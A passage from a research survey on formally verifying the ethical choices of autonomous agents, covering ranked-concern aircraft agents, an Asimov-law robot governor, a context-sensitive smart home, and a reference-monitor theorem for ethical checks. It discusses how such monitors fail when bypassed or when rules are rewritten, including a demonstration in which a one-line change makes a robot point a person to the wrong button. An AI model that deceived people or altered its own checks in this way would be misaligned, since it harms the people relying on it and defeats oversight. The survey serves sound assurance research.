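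The 2013 definition handles some ties differently, counting violations rank by rank from the most serious down. Under this definition, a plan with one serious violation and three trivial ones is better than a plan with two serious violations. Under Dennis's summary, read literally, the second plan is better because it has fewer violations in total. A proof that the agent picks the least bad plan always relies on one such definition, and someone has to decide which definition expresses the principle.

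The 2013 paper also prints the program for the brake failure, but with the ranks reversed. Damage to the agent's own aircraft has rank 4, and a collision with the manned aircraft has rank 1. By the paper's definition, an agent running this program would continue straight on. This is probably a printing error. But if a real program contained the same error, a proof that the agent follows its policy wouldn't expose it, because the agent would still be choosing the best plan by the ranks it had.

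### Three ways to search the aircraft's choices

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues claim in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) to have verified that the agent executes the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis explains in a later talk, *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023), that they branched the search in three ways.

In one verification, the plans were anonymous labels, and the checker assigned them every combination of violated ethical concerns. Four concerns give sixteen possible combinations for each plan, including no violations. The agent always selected the least unethical plan. The search did not depend on what the plans were, so it tested only the selection mechanism.

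Another search fixed the plans and their consequences and varied which plans were available. The aircraft had to make an emergency landing, and the possible sites were a field with power lines, a field with people in it, an empty public road and an empty field. The check established that the aircraft would land on the road only if there was no empty field. It could not establish a preference between the road and the field with power lines, because under the simple policy both risk only property. In a low-fuel example from 2013, which uses a longer list of concerns, the agent chooses the road. Both sites endanger critical infrastructure and break the rule against flying below 500 feet, but landing in the field with power lines also risks hitting objects on the ground and damaging the aircraft.

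The remaining search fixed the plans and consequences and varied whether each plan worked. The 2013 paper gives figures for a search of this kind, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the aircraft keeps coming. The planner then offers a left turn, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2); a return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4); and an emergency landing, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4) or objects on the ground (rank 3) and breaks the low-flying rule (rank 2). The agent tries the left turn and, if that fails too, returns to base.

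In the search, the intruder could appear or vanish at any moment and each plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four formulas of this form, one for each concern φ:

    □(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(L))

Here L is a list of concerns at least as serious as φ, including φ itself. In words, whenever the agent's chosen plan violates φ, every plan it hasn't yet tried violates a concern at least as serious. Each proof explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

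The four formulas compare only the worst concerns. After the left turn fails, an agent that chose the emergency landing over the return to base would satisfy all four, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues write that further formulas of the same kind can prove that the agent always takes the best option.

### A robot governed by Asimov's laws

The 2013 aircraft examples used hard-coded stand-ins for planners, and no aircraft flew. In 2019, Bremner and colleagues verified a decision module that also controlled a physical robot. The module is part of an ethical governor, which sits between the software that proposes tasks and the software that turns them into movements. A simulator predicts the outcome of each proposed task. If every task would let a person come too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each to intercept the person at some point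 on their path. The decision module then picks one task, and a recorder logs the process.

Bremner and colleagues encoded Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics in the module, choosing them for their familiarity rather than their adequacy. Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

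The module represents each law as a distance. For the First Law, it is how close the person comes to danger; for the Second, how close the robot gets to where someone has ordered it to go; and for the Third, how close the robot comes to danger. The module compares two tasks on the First Law's distance. If they tie, it compares them on the Second's, and if they tie again, on the Third's. It breaks any remaining ties by walking distance or waiting time. Small differences don't count once both tasks pass a threshold, so two tasks that keep the person far enough from danger are equally good under the First Law.

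*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) verified an earlier design, a consequence engine that gave each outcome a single numerical score. Allowing arbitrary scores makes the checker's search enormous or infinite, which is a reason to use rankings instead. With rankings, the checker has only three possibilities to try for each law and each pair of tasks: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. Two tasks form one pair, so the three laws give 27 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, giving 27³, or 19,683, combinations before counting the tie-breakers.

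Bremner and colleagues proved one property for each law. Suppose the robot has chosen task 1 over task 2. Then:

- either task 1 keeps the person out of significant danger, or task 2 would put the person in greater danger;
- if task 1 leaves the robot further from its ordered destination, task 2 would put the person in greater danger;
- if task 1 puts the robot in more danger, task 2 would either leave it further from its destination or put the person in greater danger.

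Together these mean that the robot breaks a lower law only when the alternative is worse according to a higher one. The resources needed for the proofs depended heavily on the number of tasks.

| | Two tasks | Three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First Law | 43 seconds | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second Law | 48 seconds | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third Law | 52 seconds | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| States in the model | 1,192 | 1,708,076 |

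Bremner and colleagues stopped their first attempt at three tasks after it had run for a week without finishing. The times in the table come from a second attempt with added assumptions, chiefly that the rankings are transitive, meaning that if task 1 is better than task 2 and task 2 is better than task 3, then task 1 is better than task 3.

All three properties above suppose that the robot has chosen a task, so a robot that never chose one would satisfy them. Bremner and colleagues therefore also tried to prove that the robot eventually chooses a task. Without the same assumptions, the model checker soon found a counterexample in which the rankings went in a circle, so no task was best and the module selected none. With the assumptions, the proof succeeded in about three days. The researchers argue informally that rankings based on real distances can't be circular. This is plausible, but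 the guarantee depends on that argument as well as on the model checker.

The proof doesn't fully cover the software that ran on the robot, for two reasons. First, the module was written in Python, but the proof is about a Java structure that a parser produced from it for AJPF. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend a checker that works on Python directly. Second, they say that three tasks are enough to verify this governor because its planner adds three, but in their rescue experiments the module compared five options: the two original destinations and the three interception points. Nobody ran the check with five tasks, though the result very likely extends to them because the module compares tasks two at a time by the same rule.

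### The robot experiments

The experiments used two Nao robots in an arena measuring 3 metres by 2.5 metres. One robot ran the governor. The other stood in for a human and walked at about 2 centimetres a second, half the speed of the first. Object A counted as dangerous and object B as safe. Bremner and colleagues report one trial for each of five experiments and describe it as representative of several.

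When the robot's own controller sent it to A and no human was at risk, it went to B instead, as the Third Law requires. When the "human" ordered it to A, it went to A. When the "human" walked towards A, the robot moved to intercept, the "human" stopped to avoid a collision, and the robot continued to B. In the fourth experiment, the robot was under orders to go to A, and it intercepted the "human" before obeying.

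The fifth experiment added a rule that, when the human is still far from danger, the robot should prefer interception points where it can wait longer. The robot chose a later point and met the "human" directly on its path. In the earlier trials it had arrived from the side because the simulator misjudged the travel times. The proof does not cover such errors. In these trials the robot compensated for them by replanning about once a second.

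### JUNO: ethical rules that change with the context

Asimov's laws keep the same order in every situation, but other values depend on circumstances. For example, people need to be able to see in the evening only if they are awake. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents JUNO, a BDI agent that adjusts its ethical encoding to the situation and passes the result to HERA, an existing ethical reasoner.

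A HERA model lists the available actions, the background facts, the possible consequences, and mechanisms such as "people can see if it is day or the lights are on". An action causes a consequence if the consequence would be absent without it. HERA can apply several ethical theories to such a model, and JUNO used two. The utilitarian reasoner adds up the utilities of each option's consequences and permits only options with the highest total. The Kantian reasoner formalises Kant's rule against using people merely as a means:

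    for every person p: means(p) → end(p)

A person is a means if the action works through some consequence that affects them, for better or worse. They are an end if one of the action's goals benefits them. The reasoner permits an action only if everyone who is a means is also an end.

The two theories can lead JUNO, an agent that controls a house, to choose different plans. JUNO can switch on the lights, switch on a games console or evacuate everyone. Playing games keeps the children quiet. If the children are noisy while a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian agent switches on the console. The Kantian agent does not, because that would be using the children to give the parent some peace. If the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents instead, both agents switch on the console, since the children will benefit from the presents.

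A context rule in JUNO consists of a condition and a set of changes to make to a default model when the condition holds. The daytime rule adds the fact that people can see. The fire rule adds danger in the house and removes the small penalty for leaving. Two rules that can apply at the same time must not give different values to the same thing.

In each pass of the reasoning cycle, the agent first perceives its environment and infers any further beliefs. It then takes the default model, applies every context rule whose condition it believes, and sends the result to HERA, which returns the permitted actions. The agent carries out one of these, or does nothing if there are none, and then removes beliefs that the action made obsolete. Because the agent selects only from the actions HERA returns, every action it takes, apart from doing nothing, is permitted by HERA, and showing this requires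 no model checking.

That general result doesn't settle what the agent will do in an emergency, so the researchers also checked a particular requirement:

    □(B fire → ◊D evacuate)

D means that the agent has attempted an action. The formula requires that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. AJPF checked every combination and sequence of contexts, and the formula held for both the utilitarian and the Kantian agent. Dennis and colleagues don't report the number of states or the running time.

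The result for the Kantian agent depends partly on utilitarian reasoning. The Kantian rule only excludes plans and doesn't rank those it permits, so on an evening with no emergency it provides no basis for choosing between switching on the lights and evacuating the house. For testing, the designers therefore had the utilitarian reasoner choose among the permitted plans. In a fire, the Kantian rule permits evacuation and the utilitarian reasoner selects it.

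The proofs about Ethan's anonymous plans and Asimov's laws show that a mechanism applies its encoding correctly, whatever the encoding contains. The fire proof tests whether the encoding leads to the conduct people want in a situation they care about, which Dennis and Fisher count as a separate class of property. This test can fail even when the mechanism is faultless, as it did for a later version of the house that reasoned by double effect and would not evacuate. Dennis and colleagues also expect residents to edit the rules themselves, for example when they change their minds about screen time. If an edit stops the house from evacuating in some context, the checker returns the sequence of events as a counterexample, so the problem can be found before a fire.

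### Best according to its beliefs

The qualification "to the best of its beliefs" applies to all three systems. Ethan's agent believes the planner's list of concerns. If the list omits a fuel truck to the left of the runway, the agent turns left into it, and every formula still holds. The Asimov robot relies on a simulator in which people walk in straight lines towards objects. In the smart home, the formula about fire still holds when the house is burning and the smoke detector is broken, because the agent never believes that there is a fire.

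Fisher, Dennis and Webster accepted this limit for agent verification in general. In a workshop talk, Fisher (2015) described the approach as verifying what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does. The proofs could still narrow an inquiry after an accident, because investigators could concentrate on where the agent's beliefs came from and whether the ranking was right.

### Other verified reasoners

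Other researchers have tried different ways to prove similar results. In *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, Mermet starts from an ethical rule that orders conflicting moral rules, derives formal properties from it, and sets out to prove that an agent's behaviour entails them. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) apply principles such as utilitarianism and double effect to whole plans and study how hard it is to compute whether a plan is ethically acceptable. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), a proposal for applying ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, recent work by Ghosh and Smith classifies actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and uses model checking on an unmanned-aircraft example, including changes of context and several agents at once.

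Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places as rules fire. In their example, a patient refuses her medicine, and a care robot must choose whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. The robot rates her mental condition and the severity of her illness from 0 to 10. Since such judgements have no sharp boundaries, it converts the ratings into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high" for severity and of "bad", "average" and "good" for mental condition. It then uses rules to derive a level of risk from these degrees and a decision from the risk. If the risk is high, the robot tries again immediately.

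Written out separately, the rules number twelve, and they become a net with twelve places and twelve transitions. Dyoub and Lisi searched the states the net can reach and found no loops, redundancies or missing rules. They then compared the rules with a reference model meant to represent expert judgement. The reference model included the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which their own rules had left out. After they added these, one of two numerical tests still failed because the robot's support for trying again later was 0.64 and the reference model required more than 0.70.

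So a rule base can be free of structural faults and still give an answer that its experts reject. The Petri net search examines the rules rather than an agent's program, so it also doesn't show that a robot would follow them. When the paper was published, Dyoub and Lisi had implemented the risk calculation and were still working on the rest.

### How far the proofs are from deployed systems

All of these systems are much smaller than deployed ones. The largest search with published figures, at 1.7 million states, covers one module choosing among three tasks. Dennis and colleagues said in 2013 that they didn't know how Ethan's method would scale. In 2021, Alves, Dennis and Fisher designed an ethical adviser for self-driving cars in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*. The adviser would, for example, recommend braking at a green light for a pedestrian hurrying across,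 and would hand control to a human driver when two plans had equal utility. The researchers left the programming and verification for later.

These researchers avoid having to deal with the size of the whole robot or vehicle by verifying only the part that makes the ethical choice, but the search still grows quickly with the number of options. Going from two tasks to three multiplied the states in the Asimov model by more than 1,400, even with assumptions that shrank the search. At anything like that rate, a faster computer would allow only one or two more tasks. Theorem proving looks better suited to this part of the problem, since a single proof about choosing the best item under a transitive ranking covers any number of items. But someone would still have to prove that the robot's code carries out that choice.

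## What must the architecture be like for such a proof to work?

A proof that an ethical module picks the best option does little to guarantee the robot's behavior if the robot can move without using the module. The rest of the architecture has to send every action through the module, and the motors have to carry out what it selects. A small theorem formalizes these requirements.

### The theorem and its conditions

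Suppose an agent works in cycles, numbered from 0. In cycle n it has beliefs Bₙ and rules Rₙ, and its planning software proposes some actions. A check compares the proposals with the rules and releases one of them, or releases a fallback action if it approves nothing before a deadline. The agent carries out the released action, aₙ, and the next cycle begins. Let perm(R, B, a) mean that the rules R permit action a when the agent's beliefs are B. Then

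    for every n: perm(Rₙ, Bₙ, aₙ)

as long as six conditions hold:

- Mediation: no action reaches the actuators except through the check.
- Soundness: the check approves an action only if the current rules permit it, given the current beliefs.
- Timeliness: the check finishes or gives up by its deadline.
- Fallback: whatever the agent believes, it has a fallback action that the rules permit.
- Controlled updates: only approved updates change the rules, the check or the fallback, and nobody approves an update that breaks one of the other conditions.
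- Faithful execution: the actuators and the interpreter that runs the program do what the program's formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each instruction does) specifies.

The proof is by induction. The conditions hold at the start of cycle 0 because the engineers install a system that meets them. Suppose they hold at the start of cycle n. By timeliness, the check releases either a proposal, which the rules permit by soundness, or the fallback, which the rules also permit. By mediation and faithful execution, the agent carries out exactly what the check released, so perm(Rₙ, Bₙ, aₙ) is true. By controlled updates, nothing in the cycle has broken a condition, so all six hold at the start of cycle n+1. The same argument applies to every later cycle.

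The proof depends almost entirely on these conditions, none of which concerns the planning software. The planner can be badly written or learned from data, and the theorem still holds if the planner can't bypass or alter the check. Computer security has long relied on the same idea. *Science of Security Historical Perspective* traces it to the "reference monitor" of 1972, a mechanism that intercepts every relevant event, blocks those that would break the policy, and is protected against tampering.

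### Dropping the conditions one at a time

Mediation is easy to lose by accident. Suppose the care robot also has a screen, where a calendar program displays the day's medication without going through the check. The visitor can read the drugs off the screen, even though the check never approved a forbidden action. Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. Enforcing this rule requires a complete list of the ways to send a message, some of which may be deep in the system.

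By design, the aircraft agent Ethan's ordinary plans don't go through its ethical policy. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), its designers assumed that separate testing or verification would cover these plans, and the theorem holds for ordinary flying only if someone does that testing or verification.

The check is unsound if, for example, it approves anything it can't prove is forbidden and relies on an incomplete prover, which can miss a prohibition.

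If the architecture doesn't guarantee timeliness, a check may never finish, leaving the agent stuck in one cycle. The agent then does nothing forbidden, but it also fails to help a patient who needs it. Engineers might add a timer that releases the unchecked proposal, but that would make the theorem false. The timer has to release the fallback instead, which someone must have shown in advance to be permissible.

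The smart-home agent JUNO shows why the fallback needs a condition of its own. Dennis and colleagues' general result for JUNO does not cover "do nothing", the action it falls back on when the ethical reasoner HERA permits none of its options. The utilitarian reasoner always permits something, because at least one option will have the highest total utility. But a Kantian or double-effect reasoner can veto every option, and JUNO then does nothing even if that is the worst thing it could do.

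Designers can deal with this by proving that the rules permit at least one available action under every combination of beliefs. Or they can rank the actions, as in Ethan and the Asimov robot, and count the least bad one as permitted. Ranking always leaves a permitted action unless the ranking is circular, but "permitted" in this approach means only "no worse than the alternatives".

If updates to the rules are uncontrolled, the theorem guarantees only that the robot obeys the latest version, which a resident, an intruder or the robot's own planner might have written. Schneider therefore wants the monitor isolated, for instance by preventing the monitored program from writing to the monitor's memory.

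Faithful execution requires correct timing as well as working motors. The theorem assumes that the check and the action happen in a single step. If the real interpreter accepts a message between them, the robot acts on a permission that has lapsed, as the care robot's first program did with the nurse.

### Why a veto cannot enforce a duty

A check that can only block actions has a limit that no choice of rules removes. Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Such a mechanism judges each run on its own and knows only the steps taken so far. If it is going to reject a run, it must do so after finitely many steps, and the rejection must be right however the run would have continued. With σ for a run and G for the set of acceptable runs, this means:

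    if σ is not in G, there is a step i such that
    no continuation of σ's first i steps is in G

Computer scientists call a set of runs with this feature a safety property, which informally means that "nothing bad happens". Schneider proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties.

The rule against telling strangers about the records is a safety property, because once the robot has told a stranger, nothing it does later repairs the violation. The duty to notify a nurse after each refusal, □(A refuse(x) → ◊A notify_nurse), is not a safety property. However long the robot has delayed, it could still notify her in the next cycle, so there is never a moment when it has definitely broken the rule. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service, and a monitor that can block everything the seller does except deliver it still can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

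Adding a deadline turns the duty into a safety property, because there is now a moment after which it is too late to comply. But Schneider points out that a monitor can halt a program and can't halt time, so it still can't enforce a limit in seconds by veto. If the limit counts the program's own steps, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before the last step, but then the robot leaves the nurse uninformed without breaking any rule.

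Secrecy raises a different difficulty, because whether the robot's words reveal something about the records depends on what it would have said if the records had been different. If it refuses to discuss heart drugs only when the patient takes them, a visitor who knows this can tell from a refusal that the patient takes them, but nobody could find the leak by examining that conversation alone. Schneider notes that mechanisms meant to prevent such leaks actually enforce a stricter rule. For the care robot, that rule might be to refuse every question about health, including harmless ones. Making a veto stricter can never break a safety property, so even a veto that blocks every action satisfies the proof.

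Later researchers gave the monitor more powers. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes the resulting hierarchy. Schneider's monitors are truncation automata, which can only end a run. Suppression automata can drop an action and let the program continue, insertion automata can add actions, and edit automata can do both. Edit automata can enforce some duties as well as prohibitions, but finite-state ones can enforce only some of the properties that a finite machine can recognise. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a patient's fall in the care robot example.

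A monitor that inserts actions needs a source for them, so Bremner and colleagues added a planner to the Asimov robot. Vetoing both of the controller's destinations would have kept the robot from injuring anyone, but not from breaking the First Law through inaction. The planner's interception points gave it a way to help. The robot may still be too slow to reach any of these points, so the planner doesn't ensure that a rescue is possible.

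### A separate governor or ethics throughout

The theorem's check is an ethical governor, separate from the rest of the agent. Ronald Arkin's design for military robots is the best-known example, and Bonnet (2016), in *Architectures for Ethical Autonomous Agents*, sets out its procedure. The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility. The robot fires only if it gets through three tests:

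1. It has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. Firing violates none of the prohibitions in the laws of war.
3. The rules of engagement oblige it to fire.

If it passes all three, it chooses a proportionate form of attack and engages. If the laws of war forbid firing, it checks whether a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded. If so, it notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner; otherwise, it reports and replans. If firing is lawful but not obligatory, it holds fire and continues the mission.

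This design easily meets the fallback condition because it treats holding fire as acceptable whenever a test fails. That makes sense for a robot whose worst mistakes are actions. But a default of inaction is much harder to defend for the care robot, whose worst mistake might be failing to call an ambulance.

Bonnet criticises Arkin's design for not representing ethical concepts explicitly and for leaving the agent unable to distinguish its ethics from its operating procedures. The architecture Bonnet developed with Nicolas Cointe and Olivier Boissier builds moral judgement into the agent's reasoning. The agent works out which actions are desirable, which are possible and which are moral according to its values and rules, then applies an ordered list of ethical principles to select the right action.

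In Bonnet's example, agent A is hiding B from C, who wants to kill B and threatens A. A can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. The three principles, from highest to lowest priority, are to satisfy the doctrine of double effect, to avoid whatever a moral rule forbids, and to do what a moral rule or desire supports. Only refusing satisfies all three. Telling the truth satisfies the first and third, and lying satisfies only the third. An agent that followed this ordering but couldn't refuse would therefore tell C where B is.

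An agent with this kind of architecture can consider ethics while it is still forming its options, and it can judge other agents by the same process. But the proof of soundness has to cover the agent's desires, values, moral rules and principles, and the processes that combine them, whereas a proof about a governor can ignore how the proposals arose. The two approaches can also work together. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* recommends designing every robot as an implicit ethical agent, with a governor as a logical but technically very challenging next step.

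### One line of code

Putting the ethics in one place also makes them easy to change. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with two Nao robots playing a version of the shell game. One robot stood in for a human, who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, the human's assistant, had the correct answer and an "ethical layer", a module that predicts and evaluates the outcome of each possible action.

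About once a second, the layer considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It inferred the human's goal from her direction of movement and assumed that she would follow any advice. It then scored the predicted outcome for each player by the player's final distance d, in metres, from the wrong button:

    q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is near 0 at the wrong button and rises towards 1 with distance. The last step combined the human's score, q_h, and the assistant's, q_e, into a single value for the action. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of the line that did this:

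| Value of an action | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| q_h | pointed out the correct button when the human was heading for the wrong one |
| q_e | went to the correct button itself, whatever the human chose |
| −q_h | pointed to the wrong button when the human was heading for the correct one |

The laboratory demonstrations included three repetitions of each experiment, but the result hardly needs more evidence because it follows from the arithmetic. A proof that the layer always selects the highest-valued action would be equally valid for all three robots. Only the condition on updates distinguishes the robots, and that condition depends on who approves the updates.

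The assistant had no goal of its own at the start of a trial and would have stood still without the layer, so the layer produced the harmful advice. A governor that could only veto actions would not have made the assistant give this advice, even with the governor's values reversed. An agent needs the power to insert actions to fulfil duties, but that power also makes a corrupted governor more dangerous.

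Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server and shutting down any that failed. They doubted that this would deter determined designers or hackers, and concluded that preventing misuse requires law and regulation. Authentication would still help the theorem by making unauthorised changes harder, but it offers no protection against a manufacturer that approves the wrong line itself. Spreading the ethics through the agent wouldn't solve the problem either, because an agent that can predict what helps a person can also predict what harms them.

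### Soar, ACT-R, LIDA and DIARC

Researchers wrote the agents in the previous section's main proofs for verification, or at least with verification in mind. General cognitive architectures, which have other purposes such as explaining human thought, meet the six conditions less neatly.

Soar has a promising place for a check, between the selection of an operator and its application. According to *Score* (2023), which describes a rule engine for a different system, a rule in Soar can add information to working memory, but only an operator can modify what is stored there. All applicable rules fire in parallel until none is left to fire. A designer would still have to confirm that no rule can write a motor command without an operator, and that rules always stop firing, since a rule that keeps adding something new could run forever.

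Learning is more of a problem. *Evaluation of Cognitive Architectures for Cyber-Physical Production Systems* (2019) explains that when Soar resolves an impasse, a process called chunking stores the result as a new rule so that the agent doesn't reach the same impasse again. Suppose the care robot checks its ethical rules by reasoning through an impasse and concludes that it may tell a certain nurse about the records. The new rule could let it skip that reasoning next time. If the hospital has since tightened its policy and the learned rule doesn't test for the change, the robot will still tell her. A check outside the learned rules avoids this, because learning then changes only what the agent proposes.

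Another option is to treat each learned rule as an update that needs approval. In *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents*, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues did this for pilots' checklists. They coded the checklists as a graph, and a Soar agent learned the best path through it offline. They then formally verified the new rules in Uppaal, a model checker for timed automata (state machines with clocks), before a second Soar agent used them online. They reported fundamental differences between Soar's representations and Uppaal's that they had yet to resolve. *Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent* likewise verifies Soar agents by translating them into Uppaal. Such a proof is about the translation, so it covers the original agent only if the translation preserves its behaviour.

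ACT-R, an architecture that psychologists use to model human cognition, has more explicit semantics. Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, found that it had a well-defined psychological theory but no formal description of its computations. They wrote one, translated it into Constraint Handling Rules, a logic programming language that already has analysis tools, and proved the translation sound and complete with respect to their semantics. But the semantics leaves out timing, the choice between competing rules, and the numerical layer that drives memory and learning.

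ACT-R's subsymbolic layer affects the theorem in two ways. Each fact in declarative memory has an activation value, which rises with recent and frequent use, and the agent may fail to retrieve a fact whose activation is too low. If the designer stores a prohibition there, the agent can in effect forget it. Rules also have numerical utilities, which change with experience and determine which matching rule fires. If "stop, this is forbidden" is an ordinary rule, it has to compete with the rule that carries out the action, and learning could make it lose. It would be safer to put the check where rules send requests to the modules that control movement and speech, so that it doesn't have to compete with other rules.

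Langenfeld, Westphal and Podelski's *On Formal Verification of ACT-R Architectures and Models* translates ACT-R, including its timing, into timed automata, with one automaton for each rule, stored fact and module. The model checker can try every choice among competing rules, so a prohibition it proves doesn't depend on the rules' utilities. But the translation assumes that the agent can always retrieve a matching fact, and the paper leaves activation to future work. A real ACT-R agent can fail to retrieve a fact, so a proof about the model doesn't automatically apply to the agent.

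A cautious verifier could assume that any retrieval might fail at any time. A proof that the agent obeys a prohibition would then hold for every pattern of activation. It would be harder to prove that the agent fulfills its duties, since in some runs it would never remember them.

Existing ethical agents in these architectures don't use this machinery much. The ACT-R agent in Hajdas's review is conversational. Its designers chose ACT-R partly for its spreading activation, which the semantics leaves out. To evaluate the agent, the designers had 64 people judge how ethical, persuasive and engaging it seemed. The review's Soar agent, which cares for patients and can disobey orders on moral grounds, came with no formal validation.

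Highstead, West and colleagues, in *Ethical Test Driven Development*, built another ACT-R agent by writing tests first and adding code until the agent passed them. The agent controls a switch that can divert a runaway tram. One version always diverted the tram, and it passed every test until the researchers put a person on the other track. The final version counts the people on each track and saves the larger number. It passes all five tests, but the researchers say that adding the case of pushing a man in front of the tram would break it.

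LIDA and DIARC seem to have no comparable published semantics. Without one, nobody can state precisely what faithful execution requires, so the proof can't start. In LIDA, pieces of information compete for a broadcast to the whole system. These competitions depend on numerical activations, so an ethical rule that has to win one is in the same position as a rule in ACT-R. DIARC, a robot architecture from Scheutz's laboratory, consists of components that run in parallel, so a designer would have to place a check in front of every component that can command hardware. Neither design rules out a governor at the motors, but a proof about that governor alone would establish little about the architecture behind it.

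*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) says rule-based architectures became less popular because they work only in domains that logical predicates can describe and need many rules written in advance. These limitations are also part of what makes rule-based agents possible to verify.

### Proving one component at a time

Engineers can use different tools to prove the six conditions. In compositional verification, each component has a contract, which states what it guarantees if the other components meet certain assumptions. For example, the care robot's check might guarantee soundness, assuming the belief store doesn't change while the check runs. If the belief store guarantees that, the two results together show that the check is sound. An engineer who replaces the speech system needs to show only that the new one meets the old contract.

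Contracts can be circular, as when the check relies on the planner to supply a fallback and the planner relies on the check to respond in time. Induction can resolve this if each component's guarantee for one cycle depends only on what the other did in earlier cycles.

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) applies the approach to a case study in urban air mobility. It divides the requirements between the human and the autonomous agent, then proves from a model of the architecture that the team is safe if both meet their requirements. Separately, it translates the agent into the input language of the model checker nuXmv and verifies the agent's behaviour there. There is no such proof for the human, who is assumed to meet the requirements.

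ACT-R suits this approach because it already consists of modules with fixed interfaces. *A Formal Operational Model of ACT-R* gives a semantics that preserves those interfaces, so a verifier can reason about how modules interact without analysing their internals. The paper uses this semantics to prove the timed-automata version correct.

Prohibitions combine especially well. Schneider showed that several monitors running together enforce all their policies, although *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* reports that composition doesn't extend to every kind of enforceable property. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) uses composition to monitor programs from inside an operating system's kernel. It turns a policy into many small automata, one for each prohibition and one for each duty with a deadline. At every event the monitor updates a shared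 memory, and then all the automata take their step using the updated copy. No automaton changes anything that another depends on, so they can run in any order.

The fallback condition doesn't combine in this way. Suppose one monitor forbids the robot to tell anyone outside the care team about the patient's drugs, and another forbids it to withhold that information from a paramedic who is treating her. Each monitor alone always leaves the robot a permitted action, but together they leave none when a paramedic who isn't on the team's list asks about the drugs. Someone has to prove that the whole set of rules always leaves a permitted action, and prove it again whenever a rule is added.

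*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report from June 2026, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. Several of its case studies use different methods for different parts of the assurance work. For a household robot at the University of Hertfordshire, researchers used model checking on the high-level rules that control its movement, speech and lights. Residents can create new behaviours for the robot, and the researchers provided support for verifying those too, which is a practical form of controlled updating.

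*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* describes another case, a spacecraft arm that has to grasp a piece of debris. Its engineers modelled the architecture in one language, wrote 20 formal requirements in another, and used the program verifier Dafny for static proofs. They also attached monitors to the running system, and these could detect faults that the engineers introduced deliberately. Tests on physical hardware then showed that the system did not fully meet requirements it had appeared to meet in simulation.

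## Does inspectable reasoning make obedience provable?

The monitors on the spacecraft arm could detect what the system did wrong. Introspectable reasoning also makes it possible to check why an agent did something, because the agent stores its reasoning in a form that people, a verifier or the agent itself can read. Verifiers use this reasoning in proofs, investigators use it after accidents, and some agents use it to check themselves while they run.

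### Proofs about reasons

A verifier can put "the robot believes that x is authorised" into a formula because a belief in a BDI program is an entry in a data structure. To evaluate B authorised(x) at some point in a run, the model checker AJPF looks for that entry. Goals and attempted actions work in the same way. Fisher (2015), in *Verifiable Autonomy*, gives an example about a patient, written here with the limits in brackets:

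    in_danger(patient) → B[controller, ≥95%] ◊[2 min] G[helper] assist(patient)

In words, if the patient is in danger, the controller believes with at least 95% probability that within two minutes a helper robot will have the goal of assisting. The formula covers only the machines' beliefs and goals, so it can be true even if nobody reaches the patient.

Checking formulas about an agent's reasons can expose faults that trials miss. Suppose a programmer has given the care robot a plan to read out the records to anyone in a nurse's uniform. The robot behaves correctly in trials where all the staff and none of the visitors wear uniforms. But the formula □(A tell(x) → B authorised(x)) fails when the checker supplies the belief that x wears a uniform without the belief that x is authorised.

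### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously log sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could find out how and why a robot caused an accident and who was accountable. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, developed the proposal into a draft open standard for a device or software module that securely records sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. In the RoboTIPS study, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues set out to build and try such a recorder and to use its data as part of a wider investigation of each incident.

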